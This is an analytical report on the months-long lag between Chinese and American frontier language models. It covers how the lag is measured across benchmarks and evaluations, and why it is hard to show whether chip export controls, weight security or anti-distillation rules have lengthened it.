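# Measured effects of chip export controls, model-weight security and anti-distillation rules on AI catch-up

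## How trailing AI developers catch up, and what the three policies try to stop

Three policies aim to keep trailing AI developers behind the leading ones for longer. The United States government restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. AI companies guard the files that contain their trained models, and their terms of service forbid rivals to train on the models' answers. Each policy blocks only some of the ways to catch up, so judging whether it has delayed rivals requires knowing how they catch up.

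The models discussed here are mainly large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date, counting only publicly released ones unless stated otherwise. The lag, or catch-up time, is the number of months since the leader first reached the follower's current capability. If a company releases a model in June that matches one the leader released the previous November, its lag is seven months. In testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) put the lag of the best Chinese models at several months or more.

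Three American developers lead: OpenAI (maker of GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). The main Chinese followers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (also called Zhipu, maker of GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and MiniMax. American companies also try to catch up with one another, but people mostly ask about the United States and China, partly because the chip controls target China. According to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), China is also the only other country with well-resourced laboratories pursuing the frontier. Anthropic has an interest in the issue because it competes with those laboratories and campaigns for tighter controls.

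Many people want a long American lead for military or commercial reasons. A long lead could also improve safety, because the leader could slow down to make its systems safer, whereas a close rival would put it under pressure to release quickly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, combined the proposal with keeping the export controls in place. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sketched a smaller version, in which a single leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on alignment work.

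### What it takes to train a frontier model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to predict what text comes next. Training sets the weights. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) divides training into two stages. In pretraining, the computer runs through an enormous quantity of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts the weights to favour whatever earned a good score. This second stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. Anyone who has the finished weights can run and modify the model without repeating the training.

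All this adjusting takes a vast number of multiplications and additions, which specialised chips perform in parallel. This computing power is called compute. Researchers measure the compute used in a single training run by counting the operations. They usually measure a company's whole stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the totals at the end of 2025 as about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and 1.2 million for Anthropic. The ranges are wide, from 1 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind. Companies also use compute to run existing models for their users, which the industry calls inference. This took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

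Developers need training data and methods as well as chips. Pretraining uses text, and the later stages use more specialised material: example answers that people have written or graded, practice tasks with a way to score them, and synthetic data, which is text that other models have produced. Methods are the design of the model and the recipe for training it. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, so a given capability takes less compute to reach. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and it roughly measures how much useful training a developer gets from its chips.

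Finding good methods is expensive because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and developers can only learn which by trying them. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas, and models that were never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, spent far less ($141 million and $216 million over roughly a year). Final runs took about 23% of that spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

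### Why a follower needs less than the first mover

If AI developers spend most of their money finding out what works, a company that already knows can save most of that money. This is the basic reason to expect followers to make the same progress faster or more cheaply than leaders did. Denain and Wu therefore predict that companies further from the frontier should put a larger share of their research compute into final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not. With only three companies and wide error bars, Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive.

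Sometimes a trailing developer learns little more from the leader than that something can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival in about seven months that came fairly close on accuracy, scoring 80% on one measure against AlphaFold 2's 90%. Something similar happened after OpenAI announced o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several other developers had reasoning models within months, and some used several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses ten times that for o1, a figure it calls speculative.

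Even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would have to carry out its own training run, which Epoch AI assumes would take three months, and the leader would also advance in that time. A route also matters for catching up only to the extent that it helps the follower more than the leader. For example, a leader might have ten units of compute and a follower one, which is about the gap Epoch AI describes when it notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. If both adopt a published method that triples efficiency, their effective compute becomes 30 and 3, and the ratio stays the same. If only the follower benefits, it becomes 10 and 3.

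### The routes

The most obvious way for a follower to catch up is to do what the leader did, with its own chips and its own researchers. Chinese developers have bought chips legally, used smuggled ones, run models on chips made by Huawei and other Chinese firms, and rented time on machines in data centres abroad. Epoch AI (2026) quotes a job advertisement in which Z.ai claims to have trained an image-generating model entirely on Chinese-made chips. Chan lists research methods that Chinese laboratories developed largely because compute was short. One is DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed to relate the words in a long text to one another, and which Z.ai has since adopted. Epoch AI points out that the other routes mainly bring a developer closer to the frontier, and that only its own innovation gives it a chance of overtaking.

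Developers can copy ideas without contact with the leader's systems. Researchers publish papers, change employers and gossip, and competitors can see from a new product which line of work has succeeded. They can also study how a model behaves and infer something about how its developer built it. Leading developers learn from trailing ones in the same ways. American laboratories read DeepSeek's papers, and their engineers can study open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

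Trailing developers can also train on the leader's answers, which the industry calls distillation. Strictly, distillation means training a smaller "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns, at each step, to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Customers typically see only the text that comes out, so in the policy debate distillation usually means the looser practice of collecting a strong model's outputs in bulk and training a weaker model on them. Distillation is a normal technique, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that frontier companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for their customers.

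Distillation is unauthorised when the model owner's terms forbid it. Anthropic, which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of this in February 2026, describes several ways a rival can use the outputs. The rival can train its own model directly on good answers, or on the step-by-step reasoning behind them. It can also have the owner's model generate thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, or grade its own model's attempts at such tasks. A rival still needs chips. Epoch AI notes that broad reasoning ability usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error, so a follower still has to build the systems for this training and pay to run them.

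Theft is the most sudden way to catch up. Anyone who copies a model's weights and has enough chips to run them immediately has the leader's capability. Stealing an unreleased model could in principle take a follower past the public frontier. Stolen weights would also allow distillation in the strict sense, since the thief could see every probability the model outputs. Stolen research secrets are less useful at first but perhaps more useful later. They do not supply a model, but they spare the follower many of the experiments behind the next one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, groups stolen weights and copied algorithmic secrets with distillation as ways for a rival to eliminate much or all of the American lead "overnight".

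A follower can also start from someone else's open model. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter piece that draws on off-the-record conversations in Beijing, repeats a claim that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5 are built on open releases from DeepSeek. By this account, Chinese companies other than DeepSeek skip much of the costly pretraining and concentrate on the later stages. AI Proem calls the claim unverified and adds that Moonshot and Z.ai have plainly done a good deal of their own engineering.

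The same piece describes a market in training data. A frontier developer might pay around $10 million for a set of expertly labelled examples, which the seller agrees not to offer to anyone else for a month or two. After that, a Chinese company buys part of the set for $1 million or $2 million.

### Which policy aims at which route

| Route | What the follower gets | Policy aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
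| Own chips: bought, rented, smuggled or home-made | Compute for experiments, training and serving users | Export controls |
| Own research | New methods | None directly, though export controls limit the experiments |
| Papers, product releases, rumour, hired staff | Knowledge of what works | None |
| The leader's answers | Training data that carries over some of its capability | Terms of service and access blocks |
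| Stolen weights | The finished model | Security |
| Stolen research secrets | Unpublished methods | Security |
| Open-weight models | A base to build on | None |
| Labelled data on the open market | Material for the later training stages | None |

The main chip controls date from October 2022, and the US government extended them in 2023. They cover advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, so they affect both what Chinese companies can buy and what Chinese factories can produce. Before that, the first Trump administration had cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and blocked sales to China of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips and come only from the Dutch firm ASML. The controls originally covered the sale of chips but not the remote use of chips that stayed abroad. A rule in force since November 2026 requires licences for some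 of that use.

Terms of service are a contract between a company and its customers, and the company has to enforce them itself. Anthropic's terms prohibit the kind of distillation it complained of. The company also doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and it looks for accounts whose requests resemble attempts to collect training data.

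Security measures are meant to protect a company's model weights and unpublished research from outside hackers and its own staff. They do less to stop knowledge from spreading when employees change jobs. An engineer who leaves with a copy of the training code has stolen it, but leaving with knowledge of which experiments failed usually isn't theft, even though it helps the new employer.

The policies also affect one another. Anthropic argues that distillation weakens export controls, because a company short of chips can draw on what its rival's chips have already produced, and that export controls limit distillation, because training the student model also takes compute. More generally, closing one route makes the others more valuable, so a trailing developer that cannot buy chips has more reason to harvest answers from a rival's model, hire researchers or steal.

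Several of the remaining routes would stay open even if all three policies worked perfectly. Chinese researchers would keep reading and publishing papers. Other Chinese developers could still use DeepSeek's published models, although a chip shortage at DeepSeek would eventually affect them too. And if AI Proem's informants are right about the data market, part of the lag comes from the month or two of exclusivity in a data supplier's contract, plus the time it takes to buy the data and train on it.

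## How far behind Chinese models are, and how that is measured

Estimates from the middle of 2026 place the best Chinese models between a couple of weeks and eight months behind the American frontier. The estimates differ mainly because they are based on different tests and ways of converting scores into months.

### Defining the lag

To calculate a lag, give every model a single score for overall capability, and let F(u) be the highest score among the leader's models released by date u. A follower's model with score s, released at time t, then has the lag

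L = t − (the earliest date u at which F(u) ≥ s)

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's capability index. The best American score had been about 150 from August 2025 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind at release, counting from when an American model first passed its score.

After that, the lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. If no stronger Chinese model had appeared by the end of May, the lag would have passed six months. The average lag over all days is therefore usually longer than the lag on release days, and reports don't always make clear which of the two they give.

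These measures all look backward. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to match the leader's current best model. The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) uses this term in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and points out that the gap is a forecast that depends on assumptions about compute, talent and much else. The two gaps can move separately. If the leader releases a far stronger model tomorrow, the forward-looking gap lengthens at once, but the backward-looking lag stays the same, because neither the follower's score nor the date on which the frontier passed it has changed. "Lag" below means the backward-looking kind unless the text says otherwise.

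Scores also rise in jumps as new models are released, so a Chinese model's score rarely equals that of any American model. scaling01 therefore gives a range for the lag, counting from the nearest American models above and below the Chinese one. The alternative is to fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. This smooths out the jumps but can hide a real break in the trend.

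### Putting many tests on one scale

Developers test models on benchmarks, which are sets of scored tasks. A benchmark can't separate the best models once they answer nearly everything correctly, and one hard enough for 2026 would have given almost every 2023 model a score near zero. To follow progress over years, researchers therefore have to combine results from many benchmarks, run on different models at different times.

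They borrow the method from school examinations. Item response theory estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers, so that two students who sat different papers can share one scale. In the simplest version, which the US government uses for AI models, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

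p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results.

The research group Epoch AI does something similar for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but it works with whole benchmarks, estimating how hard each one is and how sharply scores on it rise with ability. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. The points have no meaning by themselves, but when Epoch AI launched the index, five more points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task a model could complete.

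### What Epoch AI found

For each day from 2023 to December 2025, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and found the last date on which the best American model had scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap between the two dates averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model matched until May 2024. At the end of the period, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

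A later analysis by Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones from 1 January to 28 May 2026. This is a reasonable proxy for comparing Chinese and American models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Open-weight models trailed by four months and 8 points on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

Epoch AI's estimate that open models lag closed ones by an average of four months depends on a lenient rule. Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, so a model that was probably somewhat weaker could still count as having caught up. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average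 lag rose to six months.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points. That is less than half the seven-month average lag for Chinese models over almost the same years, probably in part because the best open-weight models of 2023 and 2024 included American ones, such as Meta's Llama. The open-weight lag is therefore a good proxy for the Chinese lag only for later years.

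### From points to months

An 8-point gap would equal four months if the frontier moved 2 points a month, but it has been moving more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 15.5 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025, or 1.3 a month. At that rate, 8 points take a little over six months to cover, close to the six months under the stricter rule. Epoch AI likens the 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

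A gap in points represents less time when the frontier improves faster. Before April 2024 the frontier gained about 8.3 points a year, so an 8-point gap represented nearly a year. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic's best models, including one it had not released to the public, were gaining 25 points a year by mid-2026. At that pace, an 8-point gap represents less than four months.

A lag measured in months can shrink even when the follower has come no closer in capability. If a policy held Chinese developers 8 points behind while the leaders sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, the measured lag would fall from almost a year to about six months, and the policy would seem to have failed. A slowdown at the frontier would lengthen the lag and make an ineffective policy look successful.

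### What the US government found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. According to NIST, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. NIST also describes CAISI as a means of advancing American leadership in AI, so it has a stake in the results, though it publishes its methods in some detail.

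In an evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It fitted the one-parameter formula above to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On CAISI's scale, a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

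On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. Some of CAISI's results appear below as percentages of tasks solved.

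| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | Public | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | Public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract patterns) | Mostly private | 46 | 63 | 79 |
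| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44 | 60 | 78 |

DeepSeek's model appears to do better on tests its developers could have seen than on those they couldn't. A developer can train on public questions or on material much like them, and distillation may inflate a model's scores in a similar way. Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks.

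The table also supports another explanation. V4 Pro looks level mostly on easy tests, where every strong model scores above 90% and there is little room for a gap. On the hacking puzzles, which are public, GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many as V4 Pro. Public questions and easy questions both make familiar benchmarks understate the lag. Keeping questions private addresses the first problem, but the second requires harder questions.

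CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model to date, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, 93% to 92%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it solved 40% to GPT-5's 74%. CAISI did not estimate the lag in months, but it found the model weaker than Anthropic's Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks that require many steps. Opus 4 was then five and a half months old, so the lag on those tasks was longer than that.

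Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall capabilities as comparable to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability as comparable to that of Opus 4.6, from February. This implies a lag of about six months overall and a little over four months in hacking. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most, but CAISI measured it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

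CAISI's test methods also affected the results. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. More important for hacking, CAISI switched off the American models' outer safety filters in that assessment to measure the most they could do, whereas ordinary customers get those models with the filters on. The results fairly compare what each developer has built, but they overstate the difference between what the public can use from each country, especially since anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

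The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimates the lag for open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten in early 2025.

### Kimi K3, and the difference between skills

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, several commentators said that China had caught up. The model has about 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model. According to Fortune (2026), Moonshot said it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, reported that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third on its index, slightly behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two models were 37 and seven days old, respectively. "China has caught up in frontier AI", a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, argued that the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month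 lag no longer held. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the new gap at a couple of weeks.

scaling01 measured the same model on two scales. On the Artificial Analysis index the lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months, and on Epoch AI's index, using an unofficial preliminary score of 155.5, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 therefore reads as a measure of everyday usefulness. Epoch AI's scale tries to capture general ability and allows for how hard each benchmark is.

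The score of 155.5 has a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. On the scores Epoch AI had published in May, the lower end is just below GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and the upper end is level with GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Given this statistical uncertainty, the lag could be anywhere from three to seven months.

Averages also hide large differences between skills. Kimi K3 entered Arena's code ranking in first place, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also near the top at writing the low-level routines that make AI chips run efficiently, a skill useful for AI research. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. scaling01 concluded that Kimi K3 had caught up in coding but much less in general.

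That is a quick change from April, when Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* described the American advantage in coding agents as large and not obviously closing. But the two judgements may refer to different things. A coding agent works for hours on a large program with little help, and a high ranking on web pages or short exercises doesn't show that a model can do that.

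The most detailed comparison that governments have published of Chinese and American models is on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test from July. One exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 reached steps 17 and 11 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models completed it in six and seven.

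The other exercise, ExploitBench, tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 made more partial progress than GLM-5.2, scoring 32% overall against 24%. The institutes called the results preliminary and did not estimate the lag in months, and their overall figure for Kimi K3's hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. Even so, the results suggest that Kimi K3 trails the strongest American models in hacking by more than a few weeks.

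### How the gap can look "effectively closed"

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, described the gap in 2026 as effectively closed. It put the best American model 39 points, or 2.7%, ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, on which a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

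The result is probably right for everyday requests such as summaries and recipes, where users will barely notice which country's model wrote the answer. But it is very weak evidence about whether a model can find a security flaw or prove a difficult theorem, because most voters don't ask for such things and couldn't easily judge the answers.

The percentage lead also depends on where the rating scale starts, which is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave all the predicted votes unchanged but cut the lead from 2.7% to 1.6%. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) contrasts the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older range appears to measure differences in test scores rather than in Arena ratings. If so, the gap did narrow, but comparing the two figures doesn't show by how much.

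Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed US models by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Such a series can show whether the gap is growing or shrinking if the method stays the same. It can't show how many months behind Chinese models are, because a 6% gap takes a month to close when the frontier is moving fast and half a year when it is moving slowly.

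### Unreleased models and Claude Mythos Preview

Leading companies don't always release their best models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. Neither Epoch AI's index nor Artificial Analysis's ranking of Kimi K3 included it. scaling01 estimated its score on Epoch AI's scale at 161, with an interval of 158 to 166. That estimate is about five and a half points above Kimi K3.

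Including it would not have changed Kimi K3's lag, because the frontier passed 155.5 in early 2026 either way and the backward-looking measure doesn't count how far the leader went afterwards. For safety, this is the measure's most serious limitation, because the time available to a leader that wants to slow down depends on how long others will need to match its newest model, released or not.

Using announcement dates raises a smaller problem. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and counting from then would add six weeks to the time a Chinese model takes to match it. But Chinese developers also use their models before releasing them, so a fair correction would add only the difference between the two delays. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States might account for about a month.

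Tests so far have not shown a Chinese model matching Mythos Preview. In CAISI's comparison with GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview led by 80% to 42% on PortBench and by 57% to 21% on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 later scored 32%. scaling01's trend lines projected that Chinese models would reach 161 points around 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. The steeper trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone reached that score in late December 2026. Z.ai's chief executive made a similar forecast, telling Elon Musk that GLM would reach "Mythos-class" before the first quarter of 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*).

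Z.ai came closer with GLM-5.3 in August. It built the model by giving GLM-5.2 much more late-stage training, without pretraining a new model, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. GLM-5.3 roughly ties with Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tying with Kimi K3 on a general index does not show that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. If no Chinese model had matched Mythos Preview by early December 2026, the lag behind that one model had already reached eight months.

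### A series of estimates

Reports from autumn 2026 differ on whether the gap is shrinking or may grow. In September, the Associated Press reported in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) that it was shrinking. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3% and called that the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months as restrictions tightened. The 3% figure can't be converted into months, and Ahmed's nine months is a possible future lag. The firmest estimates of the actual lag still date from April to July.

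A lag of four to eight months is a reasonable estimate for that period. The lower end comes from an index that relies largely on public benchmarks, and the upper end from tests that include private ones. Most of the known biases, including training towards benchmarks and the omission of unreleased American models, make the measured lag too short, so the true lag in general ability is somewhat more likely to be in the upper half of the range. For some kinds of coding the lag may be much shorter.

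The estimates below use different methods, so they don't form a single trend. The closest to a trend are changes between estimates from the same organisation. UK AISI's range for open-weight models has fallen since early 2025, and CAISI's figure fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Where CAISI named a comparable American model without stating a lag, the table gives the time between the two models' release dates.

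| Date | Follower | Lag in months | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First Chinese match for GPT-4 | 14 | Epoch AI, ECI |
| 2023 to December 2025, average | Best Chinese models | 7 (range 4–14) | Epoch AI, ECI |
| January 2023 to October 2025, average | Open-weight models, including American ones | 3 | Epoch AI, ECI |
| Early 2025 | Open-weight models | 6–10 | UK AISI |
| Most recent UK estimate | Open-weight models | 4–7 | UK AISI |
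| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, multi-step hacking and software tasks | More than 5 | CAISI, weaker than Opus 4 |
| January to May 2026, average | Open-weight models | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule | Epoch AI, ECI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | CAISI, public and private tests |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | DeepSeek's own choice of tests |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 | CAISI, similar to GPT-5.2 |
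| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 | CAISI, similar to Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, general ability | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01, unofficial ECI score |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, everyday usefulness | 1.2–1.6 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index |
| Forecast made in July 2026 | Chinese match for Mythos Preview (forward-looking) | 11 (range 9–14) | scaling01, trend lines, counted from April 2026 |

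## What it would take to show that a policy lengthened the lag

A policy has lengthened the lag if the lag is longer than it would have been without the policy. Researchers call the situation without the policy the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. The effect is therefore a subtraction with one number missing:

effect = observed lag − counterfactual lag

Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind. If they would have been five months behind had the United States never restricted chips, the policy lengthened the lag by two months. If they would have been seven months behind anyway, the policy did not lengthen it.

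Much of the public argument leaves out an estimate of what would have happened without the chip controls. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, treats the controls as a cautionary tale because the gap narrowed during three years of tightening. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites Huawei's weakness in AI chips as evidence that the controls are working. But the gap might have narrowed faster without them, and Huawei's chips might have been weak anyway.

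*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that China has advanced very quickly in solar cells and electric vehicles, where the United States applied no controls. In the chip industry, however, the complexity of each technology predicts Chinese progress better than the strictness of the controls does, so slow progress in a controlled technology may not be due to the controls.

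### Several explanations for the same seven months

If the lag stayed at about seven months, its average since 2023, while the rules tightened, that would reveal little about whether the rules had lengthened it. The table illustrates this with invented counterfactuals.

| Explanation | Counterfactual lag | Observed lag | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy made no difference | 7 | 7 | 0 |
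| The policy hurt, but also pushed followers into methods that made up the loss | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other routes were opening anyway, and the policy offset them | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| The policy will hurt, but the shortage has not yet reached the models | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The two middle rows are easy to confuse because both describe an effect that other catch-up routes cancelled. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the chip controls. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes Chinese laboratories training leading models on weaker chips that the rules still allowed, such as Nvidia's H20, and compensating with better software. If the shortage caused those software improvements, they reduce the policy's effect. If Chinese engineers would have made them anyway, then without the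 controls they could have used them on better chips, so the policy still held them back.

A delayed effect is plausible because training runs keep growing. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, China had enough AI chips to match the largest American runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and possibly enough for runs several times larger. If the trend continues, training a single frontier model will take millions of chips by 2030, and a shortage that hardly matters now could become decisive.

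A government that believed the first explanation would drop the policy, while one that believed the last would keep it and wait.

### Why the record can't settle it

The chip rules cover all of China, and there is no similar country without them to compare it with. An economist studying a new drug law might compare dozens of states that adopted it at different times. Researchers studying the chip rules have only one country to look at, and its government was also spending heavily on chips and AI over the same years.

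Epoch AI's index of model capabilities begins in January 2023, three months after the main chip export controls took effect, so it can't show how long the lag was before them.

Of the Chinese models that Epoch AI scored in 2025, DeepSeek's R1 set a new Chinese high of 139.3 points in January, an updated R1 reached 141.8 in May, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 145.3 in July, which was still the best Chinese score in December. Between releases the lag only grows, so a year of Epoch AI's daily figures contains only a few independent observations.

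Companies also respond to rules before they exist. According to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Huawei had built up several years' supply of American chips before the government closed the loopholes. Chinese chipmakers bought manufacturing tools so far ahead of need that many were probably still uninstalled in 2024. In 2019, when no significant controls applied to the memory-chip maker YMTC, it had more than 800 people working to remove American technology from its supply chain. A rule therefore affects companies' behavior before it takes effect, and they can draw on stockpiles afterward.

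Even without a stockpile, a ban on buying chips takes time to affect models, because a developer has to install the chips, run experiments, train a model and test it. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with the October 2022 rules, and the October 2023 rules then banned it. DeepSeek's V3 appeared 14 months later, in December 2024. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen noted that DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s, for about 2.8 million chip-hours. V3's quality is therefore weak evidence of the ban's eventual effect.

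OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. The method behind these models helped followers, who could copy it cheaply. It probably also sped up progress at the frontier, which by itself shortens a lag measured in months. The US government tightened the chip rules again in December 2024, in the middle of this shift, so comparing the lag before and after that date would mix the effect of the rules with both effects of the new method.

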